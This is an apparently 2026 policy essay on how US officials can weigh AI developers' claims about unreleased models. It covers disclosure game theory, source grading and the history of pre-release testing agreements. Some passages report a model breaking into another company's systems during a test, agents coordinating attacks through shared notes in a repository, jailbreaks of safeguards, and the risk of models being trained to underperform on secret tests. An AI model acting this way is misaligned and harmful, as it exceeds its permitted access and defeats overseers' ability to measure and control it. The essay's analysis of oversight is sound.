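Suppose a diplomatic message must stay secret for 20 years and its network takes four years to upgrade. An adversary can copy the message now and decrypt it later, so it is at risk unless the break is at least 24 years away. If an AI discovery cut *z* from 30 years to 15, an adversary could read the message while it still had to be secret. A text that matters for only a day would be safe, because the upgrade would be finished long before the break. Officials can estimate *x* and *y* themselves, but the companies' disclosures bear on *z*. The agencies have published no estimate of how much the disclosures changed their estimate of *z*.

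The official claims differ a good deal in what supports them:

| Claim | Who made it | What it seems to rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Companies disclosed discoveries that affect cryptography in use | The three agencies | Officials know first-hand that they received the disclosures, but the findings came from the companies |
| Adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later | NSA | Probably the agency's own intelligence |
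| The discoveries, alongside quantum computing, are a "significant threat" | NSA | The agency's judgement, with no published evidence |
| There is no "immediate and widespread threat" | The three agencies | An assessment they made together with the companies |
| The warning concerns a different discovery from Anthropic's published one | An unnamed US official | That official's word |

The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* confirms that the agencies made the joint assessment with the companies involved. That could mean that government mathematicians reproduced each result and discussed it with the people who found it, or that the companies explained why there was no cause for panic and officials agreed. The NSA could have done the first, since cryptography is one of its specialities. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, relays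 a report that the agency had spent months using AI to check cryptographic standards and was keeping the results secret. If so, it had evidence besides the companies' account, at least for the standards it had checked.

Claims about cryptographic attacks are unusually easy to check because a mathematician can test an attack from a written description. CISA, by contrast, could not test Anthropic's account of Mythos without the model. But even the NSA could not tell from the attacks it received whether the companies had shared everything their models had found.

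Later statements added less support than their number suggests. CNA reported that when White House officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX on 3 December, the two sides "reiterated the government's assessment" that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The White House announced no new checking. The same day, PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that the companies also supported the call for upgrades. LBC's *'Do not ignore this'* lists eight signatories to their joint statement, including Anthropic and OpenAI. If those two supplied the original findings, as the Financial Times reported, their signatures add no independent confirmation.

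Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." According to Cornelißen, Cloudflare also brought its own deadline for post-quantum encryption forward to 2027. The earlier deadline is better evidence than a signature because upgrading early costs money. But Prince may have been relying on the same findings as the NSA, in which case their alarm should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

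### What a usable briefing requires

Officials should send their questions in writing before the meeting. Otherwise the company chooses the subject, and a good demonstration can use up the hour. For a briefing on a new attack against encryption, the questions might be:

- Which systems and key sizes does the attack affect, and what would it cost to carry out on computers that exist today?
- Which version of the model found it, with what tools, how much computing power and how much human help?
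- What else did the model attack, how hard did it try, and where did it fail?
- Which of your claims describe something you have observed, and which are predictions?
- Who else knows about this, and whom may we tell?

Test conditions can change what a result means. A model that finds a flaw overnight without help poses a different problem from one that needs three expert cryptographers and a month to find the same flaw. A result obtained with safeguards switched off also means something different if attackers will only ever get the version with safeguards on.

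Companies also need to report what their models failed to do, and how often they tried. Suppose a developer says that its model never broke into a certain kind of control system. If the model made 20 independent attempts under the same conditions, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With 300 attempts, the limit falls to about 1%. Someone who hears only that the model "could not do it" can't tell these cases apart.

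Altman's testimony about GPT-5 shows why officials should keep observations separate from predictions. He said that OpenAI was not training the model, which an inspector with access to the company's computing records could in principle have checked. He also said that it had no plans to start within six months. This was a statement of intention, and the company could have changed its plans the following week without having lied. An official who summarized both statements as "no GPT-5 before the winter" would have recorded a forecast that Altman did not make.

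Somebody should write that note on the day of the briefing, recording who was present, the model version, the exact claims and any limits on sharing them. Officials change jobs, and without a record nobody can check a year later whether a company's predictions came true. Schumer's argument about candour applies here too, because companies may say less if they expect their words to become public. A confidential record with a short public summary would solve much of that problem. Officials should agree the limits on sharing before they hear anything sensitive, or they may learn of a danger and find they have promised not to tell the people who could fix it.

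Finally, officials need a second source that didn't get its information from the first. Outside cryptographers served as one for Anthropic's lattice papers. For a claim that has to stay secret, the second source could be an agency's own specialists, a rival developer with a similar model, or a government testing centre with its own access. The two House Democrats who wrote to their committee chairman on 30 November wanted a sensible version of this, a classified session with Anthropic, OpenAI and officials from CISA, the federal standards institute NIST and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Members could then hear the companies' claims and ask the government's own experts whether they had checked them.

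## Reading information that comes from an interested source

An official who hears a developer describe an unreleased model has to allow for what the company wants the government to do. This is hard because a developer can gain from sounding either alarming or calm.

Alarming claims can benefit the AI developers who make them. If officials believe that a new model can break into power grids, they may pay its developer to help defend the grids, and investors may conclude that such a dangerous model must also be valuable. A warning that China is catching up supports limits on AI chip exports, and those limits hold back Chinese rivals. Expensive safety rules also cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than a large one. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency in 2023, he may well have been worried about the technology, but OpenAI could also have afforded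 the legal costs of getting a license.

On the other hand, developers have reasons to understate a model's risks. An official who thinks a model is harmless has no reason to delay its release, and a delay of a few months could cost the developer a good part of the model's sales. A court could later use a company's written warning to a government to show what the company knew. Many companies would also rather not need a licence.

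A company might want the defence ministry to think its model is extraordinarily capable and, at the same time, want the regulator to think its safeguards are solid. So officials have to ask what the company wants them to believe for each decision.

The company may also believe what it says. Some people join AI developers because they think the technology is dangerous. But sincerity doesn't remove the problem, which arises whenever the source wants the government to do more, or less, than officials would choose if they knew the same facts. An executive who thinks governments react too slowly may slightly inflate an estimate for the public good.

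*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the economic theory on this subject into two groups. In one, the source can say anything and nobody can check it. In the other, the source can withhold evidence but can't lie about it.

### Claims that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of unverifiable talk. In a simple version, the danger from an AI model is a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows *t* and the official doesn't. The developer makes a statement, which in itself neither helps nor hurts the developer, and the official decides how strongly to respond. The official wants a response equal to *t*, but the developer wants *t* + *b*, where the bias *b* is 0.05.

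If the official believed exact figures, the developer would add 0.05 to the true figure. The official would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the developer would add more, and exact figures would soon be useless. Rough categories can remain useful because a developer that exaggerates has to report a whole category higher, which may bring a much stronger response than it wants.

Two conditions fix the boundaries. An official who hears a category responds with its midpoint, which is the best guess. A developer whose model lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the categories on either side, so its preferred response, *t* + *b*, must lie halfway between their midpoints. If the category below the boundary has width *w* and the one above has width *w*′, the halfway point is *t* + (*w*′ − *w*)/4. Setting that equal to *t* + *b* gives

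*w*′ = *w* + 4*b*.

Each category must therefore be 0.2 wider than the one below it. Three categories fill the scale if *w* + (*w* + 0.2) + (*w* + 0.4) = 1, which makes *w* about 0.13. Four categories can't fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2.

| Message | True danger | Official's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

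If the bias is 0.25 or more, the second category would have to be wider than the first by at least the whole length of the scale, so only one category is possible and the government learns nothing from what the developer says. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such categories exist, but confirmed the result.

The "high" category covers more than half of the scale, so a company that gains from alarm is least precise when it gives a warning. If the developer wants a weaker response than the official does, the table reverses, with boundaries at 0.53 and 0.87, and the developer's warnings are more precise than its reassurances. Smith makes the general point in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9* that sources may be able to communicate more precisely about the situations they like least.

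Such talk is still useful. With three categories, it reduces the official's typical error (root mean square) from 0.29 with no information to 0.13. The official also isn't misled on average, because each response is right on average for its category.

That last result depends on the official being able to respond by degrees, but many government decisions are closer to yes or no. In Smith's yes-or-no case, a developer with a bias of 0.05 asks for action whenever the danger is above 0.45, although the official would want to act only above 0.5. The official still does best to agree, because the average danger in the cases where the developer asks is 0.725. So even a small bias can change borderline decisions, such as whether to delay a release.

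This assumes that what the developer wants depends at least partly on the facts. A company that wanted the largest possible contract regardless of the facts would always send the message that brought in the most money, so the official would learn nothing from it.

### Results that a developer can show or withhold

Officials can check some evidence, such as test logs. But a developer that can't lie about its results can still practise selective disclosure, saying only true things while choosing which to reveal.

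In theory, an interested source shouldn't gain much by withholding unfavorable information. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller truthfully says that a box holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reaches a similar conclusion about "persuasion games", such as one between a regulated firm and its regulator. If the regulator can detect any withholding, it should assume that the missing information is very bad, so the firm does best by revealing everything.

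Suppose each developer has scored its safeguards from 0 to 1, every score is equally likely, and officials know the scores exist. If all developers kept quiet, officials would assume an average score of 0.5, so any developer with a better score would publish it. The average among those still silent would then be 0.25, which gives developers between 0.25 and 0.5 a reason to publish too. This continues down to zero, in a process economists call unravelling.

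Unravelling fails if the official doesn't know whether there is a score. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers keep quiet about things like earnings forecasts. In his model, a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer ran the test, and that a developer with no score can't prove it. Let *T* be the score below which a developer keeps quiet. An official who hears nothing faces two possibilities:

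- The developer has no score. This has probability ½, and the official's best guess is then ½.
- The developer has a score below *T*. This has probability *T*/2, and the average score is then *T*/2.

The official's overall estimate is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, or (1 + *T*²) ÷ 2(1 + *T*). A developer with a score of exactly *T* must do equally well by publishing or keeping quiet, so this estimate must equal *T*. That gives

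*T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0,

and *T* is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A developer that wants to look safe withholds every score below that.

In about 71% of cases the official hears nothing, and in 29% of those silent cases the developer is hiding a bad score. Hidden scores average 0.21, but the official's best possible estimate from silence is 0.41, about twice as high. A developer that wants to look powerful can likewise publish its successes on capability tests and withhold its failures. Sutherland asked for the problems that OpenAI's mathematics model had failed to solve, which would have filled this kind of gap.

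The developer can also hide how much evidence it has. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a trader who hides low returns by presenting part of a trading record as the whole. Similarly, a company that attacked its own safeguards in 30 ways could present the ten attacks that failed as its full set of tests.

Officials can interpret a company's silence better if they know what testing it does. If they are 90% sure that a score exists, the threshold falls from 0.41 to about 0.24, and at 99% it falls to 0.09. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) proves more generally that silence is a stronger sign of concealment when the source is more likely to be informed. A published testing policy is therefore useful even if the results stay secret. If a company has promised to test every model for hacking ability, officials should be suspicious of a briefing that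 leaves out hacking.

Silence can also have an innocent explanation. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* describes a model in which everyone knows the evidence exists but disclosing it brings some loss, such as giving away a trade secret. If all scores are equally likely and the loss equals 0.1 on the same scale, a developer withholds every score below 0.2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to limit what they reveal about training data, such as protecting intellectual property and model security. Silence about training data is therefore fairly weak evidence of bad news. Silence about a safeguard test is stronger evidence, because a company can usually give officials a score without revealing how it trained the model.

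### What a duty to report changes

Suppose a law required developers to file, for each test on a list, either the result or a signed statement that they didn't run it. A company with a bad score could then pretend to have no score only by telling a lie that an investigator could expose. Even a duty to state only whether a result exists would help a lot, because officials could then assume the worst about any result a company refused to show. In the example, the threshold would then fall from 0.41 to zero.

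The law would need a way to check a claim that a company did not run a test, perhaps from computing records or interviews with staff. It would also have to deal with companies that avoid a test because they fear the result. Requiring companies to run the listed tests would solve that, but only for dangers that somebody thought to include.

Heavier penalties do not always produce more disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses a result Dye published in 2017, in which larger damages for non-disclosure lead sellers to disclose less. The paper notes that people sometimes call this an insurance effect, because buyers who expect compensation if a seller hid bad news will pay more to a seller who says nothing. A fine paid to the treasury does not compensate anyone who relied on the silence, so the effect probably matters less for AI reporting laws. The paper also describes a 2024 model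 by Schantl and Wagenhofer, in which firms reveal their very worst news because hiding it would hurt their reputations too much. In that model, firms usually disclose less of the very bad news when the risk of lawsuits is lower.

### What more sources add

Officials can also ask someone who benefits from the opposite conclusion. Suppose a critic who wants the developer's safeguards to look weak also has an even chance of having the score, independent of whether the developer has it. The developer publishes good scores and the critic publishes bad ones, so the score has an even chance of being published whether it is good or bad. If neither publishes anything, the official can therefore keep assuming 0.5.

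A second source with the same interest as the first is much less useful. Suppose the second source is another developer that uses the same safeguards and also wants them to look strong. The chance that at least one company has the score rises to 75%, which lowers the publication threshold from 0.41 to 0.33, but neither company will publish a score below 0.33.

Frontier developers compete for customers, which gives each a reason to point out faults in the others' models. But they may all want lighter liability or more public money for data centres, so when five developers agree on those subjects, their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than a statement from one of them.

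Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari note that having several sources can help even when nobody can check what they say, but how much it helps is less clear. Smith describes work by Battaglini in which two sources can reveal the whole truth because each would suffer if their stories disagreed, although that outcome fails a test of stability. *Monotonic Cheap Talk* (Lu, 2018), a preliminary paper, studies outcomes in which the official never learns everything. In those outcomes, the sources keenest on strong action are informative when little action is needed, and the sources keenest on weak action are informative when a lot is needed. Officials should therefore give more weight to a company's claim when it runs against the company's usual interest, such as a reassurance from a company that usually gains from alarm.

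Laboratory evidence also suggests keeping expectations modest. In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Vespa and Wilson set up a game in which the receiver could in theory learn the whole truth. The senders exaggerated, and the receivers usually learned only part of it.

A company's claims can be more informative if it has to tell two audiences the same thing. Smith describes Gigler's 1994 model of a firm that wants investors to think demand is high and a competitor to think it is low. The firm can't convey useful information about demand to either in private, but a public statement can be informative because exaggeration that helps with one audience hurts with the other. A developer may be in a similar position with investors and regulators. Officials should therefore compare what a company tells them with what it tells investors, and they have some reason to prefer a public statement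 to a private briefing.

### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence analysts often grade a source separately from its claim. In the system that NATO forces use, sometimes called the Admiralty Code, analysts rate the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and the claim from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable). They use F for the source or 6 for the claim when they have no basis for a judgement. The grades are separate because a reliable source can pass on a mistake and a source with a terrible record can be right.

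Suppose an imaginary developer tells officials that its unreleased model took control of a simulated power grid in six of ten attempts, that its safeguards will stop the public from using the model this way, and that Chinese developers will match it within six months. The company wants a contract to defend the grid, hopes to release the model next month, and supports tighter limits on chip exports. An official might grade its claims like this:

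| Claim | What the company gains | Source | Claim grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six successes in ten attempts | A stronger case for the contract | B: government tests confirmed most of its earlier results | 3: possible, though its last model succeeded only once in ten |
| The safeguards will hold | A release without delay | D: outsiders quickly broke two earlier sets that it had called strong | 6: nobody outside the company has tried to break these |
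| Chinese rivals will catch up in six months | Support for export limits | F: it has no record of such forecasts | 2: probable, since they matched its last two models in about that time |

The source has three different letter grades because its record differs by subject. A single grade for the company would hide how much better its test reports are than its promises about safeguards.

The code has no grade for motive, so the official should record the company's interest alongside the grades. That interest helps to show which claims to check first, though it does not make them false. Here the safeguards come first, because the company has a poor record, nobody else has tested them, and the release is a month away. If a government testing centre reproduced the attack on the grid, the first claim would move from 3 to 1. The success rate would still be uncertain, since six successes in ten independent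 attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

### Where the models fall short

The unverifiable-talk model assumes that the official knows the developer's bias, but officials dealing with a real company may not even know the bias's direction. When a company says "high", the official should assume a danger of about 0.73 if the company wants a response 0.05 too strong, and about 0.93 if it wants one 0.05 too weak. An official who isn't sure which kind of company is talking can't choose between these estimates, and finding out what the company wants from the decision would help more than further theory.

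The examples also reduce a briefing to one number, but a real briefing covers many subjects, which can help officials. Smith shows that a source that always wants a stronger response can still be informative about things that do not affect the response. For example, a developer that wants officials to be more alarmed may still tell them honestly whether its model is better at hacking or at biology, provided that either answer would alarm them equally.

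Finally, the basic models describe a single encounter, while developers deal with the same officials year after year. Smith reports that company managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, and suggests that some may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) offers another explanation, that uncertainty about the cost of disclosure can itself lead firms to reveal bad news systematically. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) generalizes Dye's model, in which managers always apply the threshold, to include firms that apply it only some of the time.

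Officials can encourage companies to report bad results by keeping records of how accurate their past reports were, because a company that hides a bad result then risks being believed less next time. But a company could be honest about small matters so that officials will believe it about a large one. A good record on test results is therefore weaker evidence of honesty when a whole release depends on the next result.

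## Getting notice of and access to unreleased models in the United States

An official who doubts a developer's account of an unreleased model can ask to test it. Since 2024, US government testers have tested some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Testing gives officials much better evidence than a briefing, but they can test only the models that developers give them access to.

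Advance notice means telling a government that a model is coming, while pre-deployment access lets a government or outside tester use the model before release. Officials can know about a model without being able to test it, as CISA did with Mythos.

### How a test before release works

A full test has six steps, and somebody has to make a choice at each one that affects how much officials learn.

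1. Notice: the developer tells officials that a model is on its way. Early notice gives testers longer to prepare, but the developer may not yet know how good the model will be.
2. Terms: the two sides agree how many days the test will last, where the model will run, who may use it and what the testers must keep secret.
3. Delivery: the developer supplies either an early version or something close to the release version, with its safeguards on or off.
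4. Testing: officials set the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer system, and choose how much time and which tools it gets.
5. Findings: the testers tell the developer what they found, and perhaps also other agencies, Congress or the public.
6. Release: the developer goes ahead, changes the model or holds it back. The terms may or may not oblige it to wait for the results.

Testing an early version gives the developer time to fix whatever the testers find. But training may continue after the test, so the results can understate what the released model can do. Testing the release version avoids that problem but happens late, when the developer may already have promised the model to customers.

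Testers need a model with its safeguards off to measure what it can do, because if it refuses to attack a practice network, they can't tell whether it lacks the skill or is following its safety training. They also need a version with the safeguards on to find out how easily an ordinary user could bypass them. Ideally they would test both, which takes longer.

They also need to see more than the model's final answers. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests would check only whether it booked the right flight, so they would miss a serious mistake it made in the process.

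### The first agreements and the joint tests of 2024

Seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023 to test new models before release, partly with independent experts, but they did not promise to give the models to a government.

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, but its announcement did not mention any power to delay a release.

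That autumn the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published a report on each. For both reports, each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with older ones, because a raw score means little on its own. Both reports cover biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet report also covers safeguards.

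In one hacking test, the US testers gave o1 a set of 40 public challenges. It solved 18 (45%), while the best of the older models solved 14 (35%). Luck could explain a good part of the difference, although o1 solved three challenges that no other model in the comparison solved. Publicly known tricks got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases.

Both reports warn that the testers had limited time and resources, that the findings are preliminary, and that longer testing might have changed the conclusions. Neither assesses whether the model was safe to release. The version of o1 the testers received also had trouble using software tools. The testers adapted their set-up to cope, but the model's scores may still have been too low.

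The public got the test results only after the models were released. The report on Sonnet came out four weeks after Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the report on o1 came out about two weeks after OpenAI released it on 5 December. Even so, anyone could then read how the testers had worked and argue with them.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, CAISI (the US institute's name by then) unveiled agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. According to MeriTalk, CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

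NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

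The figure of 40 tests shows little beyond the fact that testing had become routine. CAISI tests models both before and after release, and the announcement doesn't give separate counts. It also doesn't give the length of the tests or how many led a developer to change something.

### The executive order of June 2026

The White House was also preparing an executive order. In the spring, officials reportedly briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on it, and an early draft would have made government vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft gave the government access to a model for up to 90 days, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

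President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June allows the government up to 30 days to examine the industry's models. If these accounts are right, the industry helped set that limit.

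The full text is public, as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Its main provisions on unreleased models are these:

- Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA then decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners".
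- They can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
- Nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as running up to the public release. If the partners then have the model for some weeks, officials who got the full 30 days will have seen it well over a month before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only a week.

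The order defines a covered model only by its hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would apparently not be covered. CAISI's agreements are broader, and the public documents don't explain how its tests fit with the process under the NSA.

The ban on licensing applies only to that part of the order, and another clause preserves any authority that agencies already have by law. The government therefore kept its export controls, which it soon used.

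### The framework finalised in August

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. An official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that they had finished by early August, but gave no details. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to three people who spoke to Axios for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

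What outsiders know of its contents therefore comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, collected the main reported details:

- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined either of those conditions.
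- Companies should submit models that are as close to launch-ready as possible.
- Officials from several agencies will run the review.
- The models will sit in high-security environments that log access in detail, and there will be limits on employees' access to them.

Nolan thinks the last item might limit a developer's use of its own model while the government tests it. That would be a big change, because it would interrupt internal deployment. But the limits might apply only to the copy under review, as the leaked wording is unclear.

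Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are apparently exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Nolan points out that the exemption covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. This matters less than it seems, since Chinese developers were unlikely to submit their models anyway, and US testers can download an open model once it is out. But they lose the chance to examine an American open model before release, when a warning would help most because the developer can't recall the model afterward.

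The four US arrangements differ a good deal:

| Arrangement | When officials get the model | Version they get | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments of July 2023 | No promise of government access | None promised | Whatever the companies report |
| Agreements of August 2024 | Before and after release | Varied by model | Two joint reports in 2024 |
| Agreements of May 2026 | Before and after release | Often one with reduced or no safeguards | A total number of evaluations |
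| Framework of August 2026 | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Reportedly close to the release version | Nothing, unless a company or official volunteers it |

### GPT-5.6, Meta and Astra

The government intervened in two sets of releases before the framework was ready. In June 2026 the administration blocked access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds, then restored it after negotiating with the company. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that the government used an export control order and that the shutdown lasted 19 days.

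Next, the government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model's abilities, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI agreed, and released the model to everyone on 9 July. De Mooy says that the restricted stage lasted two weeks, that roughly 100 organisations were approved, and that no criteria for choosing them were published.

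The order gives the government access before the partners, but with GPT-5.6, the partners seem to have had the model while officials were still assessing it. De Mooy adds that nobody had defined when the review period began, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended.

It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI consented freely. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases and that companies decide their timing and scope, according to Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut off a rival's models. De Mooy thinks companies probably complied because resisting would have been worse for them, which seems likely, though nobody at OpenAI has confirmed it.

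Two weeks of restricted access gives people little time to fix security flaws. By the earlier estimate, officials need about eight weeks' warning before attackers get a comparable model. If the government had a model for the full 30 days and trusted partners then had it for two weeks, the total would be 44 days, about 12 days too few. Safeguards on the public version might make up the difference by slowing attackers down. The 90 days in the May draft would have been enough even without those safeguards.

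Much less is public about Meta. It was not among the five developers whose agreements CAISI had announced by May, though it attended the August meeting. Officials had an obvious reason to want access to its models, because that week Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a hacking test. According to Nolan's summary, the outside firm running the test had given the model internet access by mistake. Neither Meta nor the government has to say whether Meta has since submitted a model for review.

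OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. In early September, Altman said that the company had submitted the model for government review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He did not say which version officials tested, for how long, what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

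The public therefore knows less about the government's review of Astra, a far more dangerous model, than about its tests of o1 in 2024. Officials may have found serious problems that OpenAI then fixed, or they may have had a few days with a nearly finished model and found nothing. The word "productive" could describe either case, and it came from OpenAI, the company under review.

### The argument over secrecy

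On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold parts of it, but argue that the public should know the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They add that Congress needs the same information to write laws. Earlier that month, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the framework and the legal reasoning behind it, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

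The signatories also think the framework helps the largest developers. Gold reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) relays the coalition's complaint that only the big companies know the rules.

Exemption could help open developers as well as hurt them. They avoid a month's delay and the cost of a secure test, but they lose out if customers start to treat government review as a seal of approval and avoid unreviewed models. Nolan reports both arguments, and there is little evidence yet about how customers will behave. A small company with a closed model has a clearer grievance, because it may not know whether the framework applies to it.

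Some critics object to the government's power more than to its secrecy. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the White House was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned, in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware, that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies they are in conflict with. In October, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argued that the government's power to punish AI companies still had few clear limits. The worry has some basis, since the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

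The best case for confidentiality is for keeping the tests themselves secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if it wants to stay below the threshold. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with the government's AI centre, made a similar point in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, saying that models learn widely distributed tests and that good ones rely on questions no model has seen.

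Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests that the framework is mainly meant to give the government a military head start. Early access could help it attack and defend computer networks, and it would want to keep that private. The column adds that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the government has less to hide than its critics fear.

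Both arguments justify keeping test questions and findings about particular weaknesses secret, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding the length of a review or the grounds for extending one. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have long given public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She suggests doing the same for AI and publishing yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. An adversary would learn very little from these figures.

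Her proposal that a release should go ahead by default when the review period ends is more debatable. It would protect developers from endless delay, but if the testers were short of staff or the developer was slow to answer questions, the company could release its model just by waiting. Letting officials extend the review if they gave written reasons would deal with that, as long as they could not renew the extension indefinitely.

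### Changes since October 2026

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is a new voluntary document from the White House and several leading companies. On 13 October, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) described it as mostly a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' voluntary safety pledges.

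Two former officials told the Associated Press that by 8 November, staff at CAISSI (the renamed CAISI) had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that officials might soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought the centre might gain influence and money. CAISSI had stopped publishing results, so outsiders would struggle to tell which view was right.

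Foreign testers also could not count on access. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI might not get the companies' new models. By mid-October it had regained access, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #190*.

### What officials cannot learn from a test before release

The order's 30-day period applies only if a company plans to release a model, so it never begins for a model meant only for the company's own staff. For example, the order did not require OpenAI to show anyone its mathematics model, and the government learned of Anthropic's lattice findings because Anthropic chose to send it drafts.

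Officials have some access to such models. Developers can ask officials about a model under development, and CAISI had tested some unreleased models by May. But the developer decides whether to ask, and a company with no release to protect has less to gain from asking.

By the time officials test a nearly finished model, much of its internal use has also already happened. If the 30-day rule had applied to GPT-4, and OpenAI had gone straight to a public release, officials would have got the model in February 2023, about six months after its training ended. They would not have seen earlier versions or any helpful-only version unless OpenAI had offered them. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards removed, which partly solves this, but testers still can't see what permissions a model has inside the company.

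Some behaviour appears only when many copies of a model work together over a long period. According to Nolan's account of a conference talk, OpenAI researchers traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when AI agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for each other in a software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial methods of attack and divided up the work. A month of tests on a single copy of the model would probably have missed this behaviour.

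Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends reviewing developers instead of individual models because a frontier system's abilities depend partly on the software around the model and the computing power it can use, both of which a company can change after a test. Reviewing developers would also cover models they never plan to release, though officials would then need to see internal records as well as a copy of a model.

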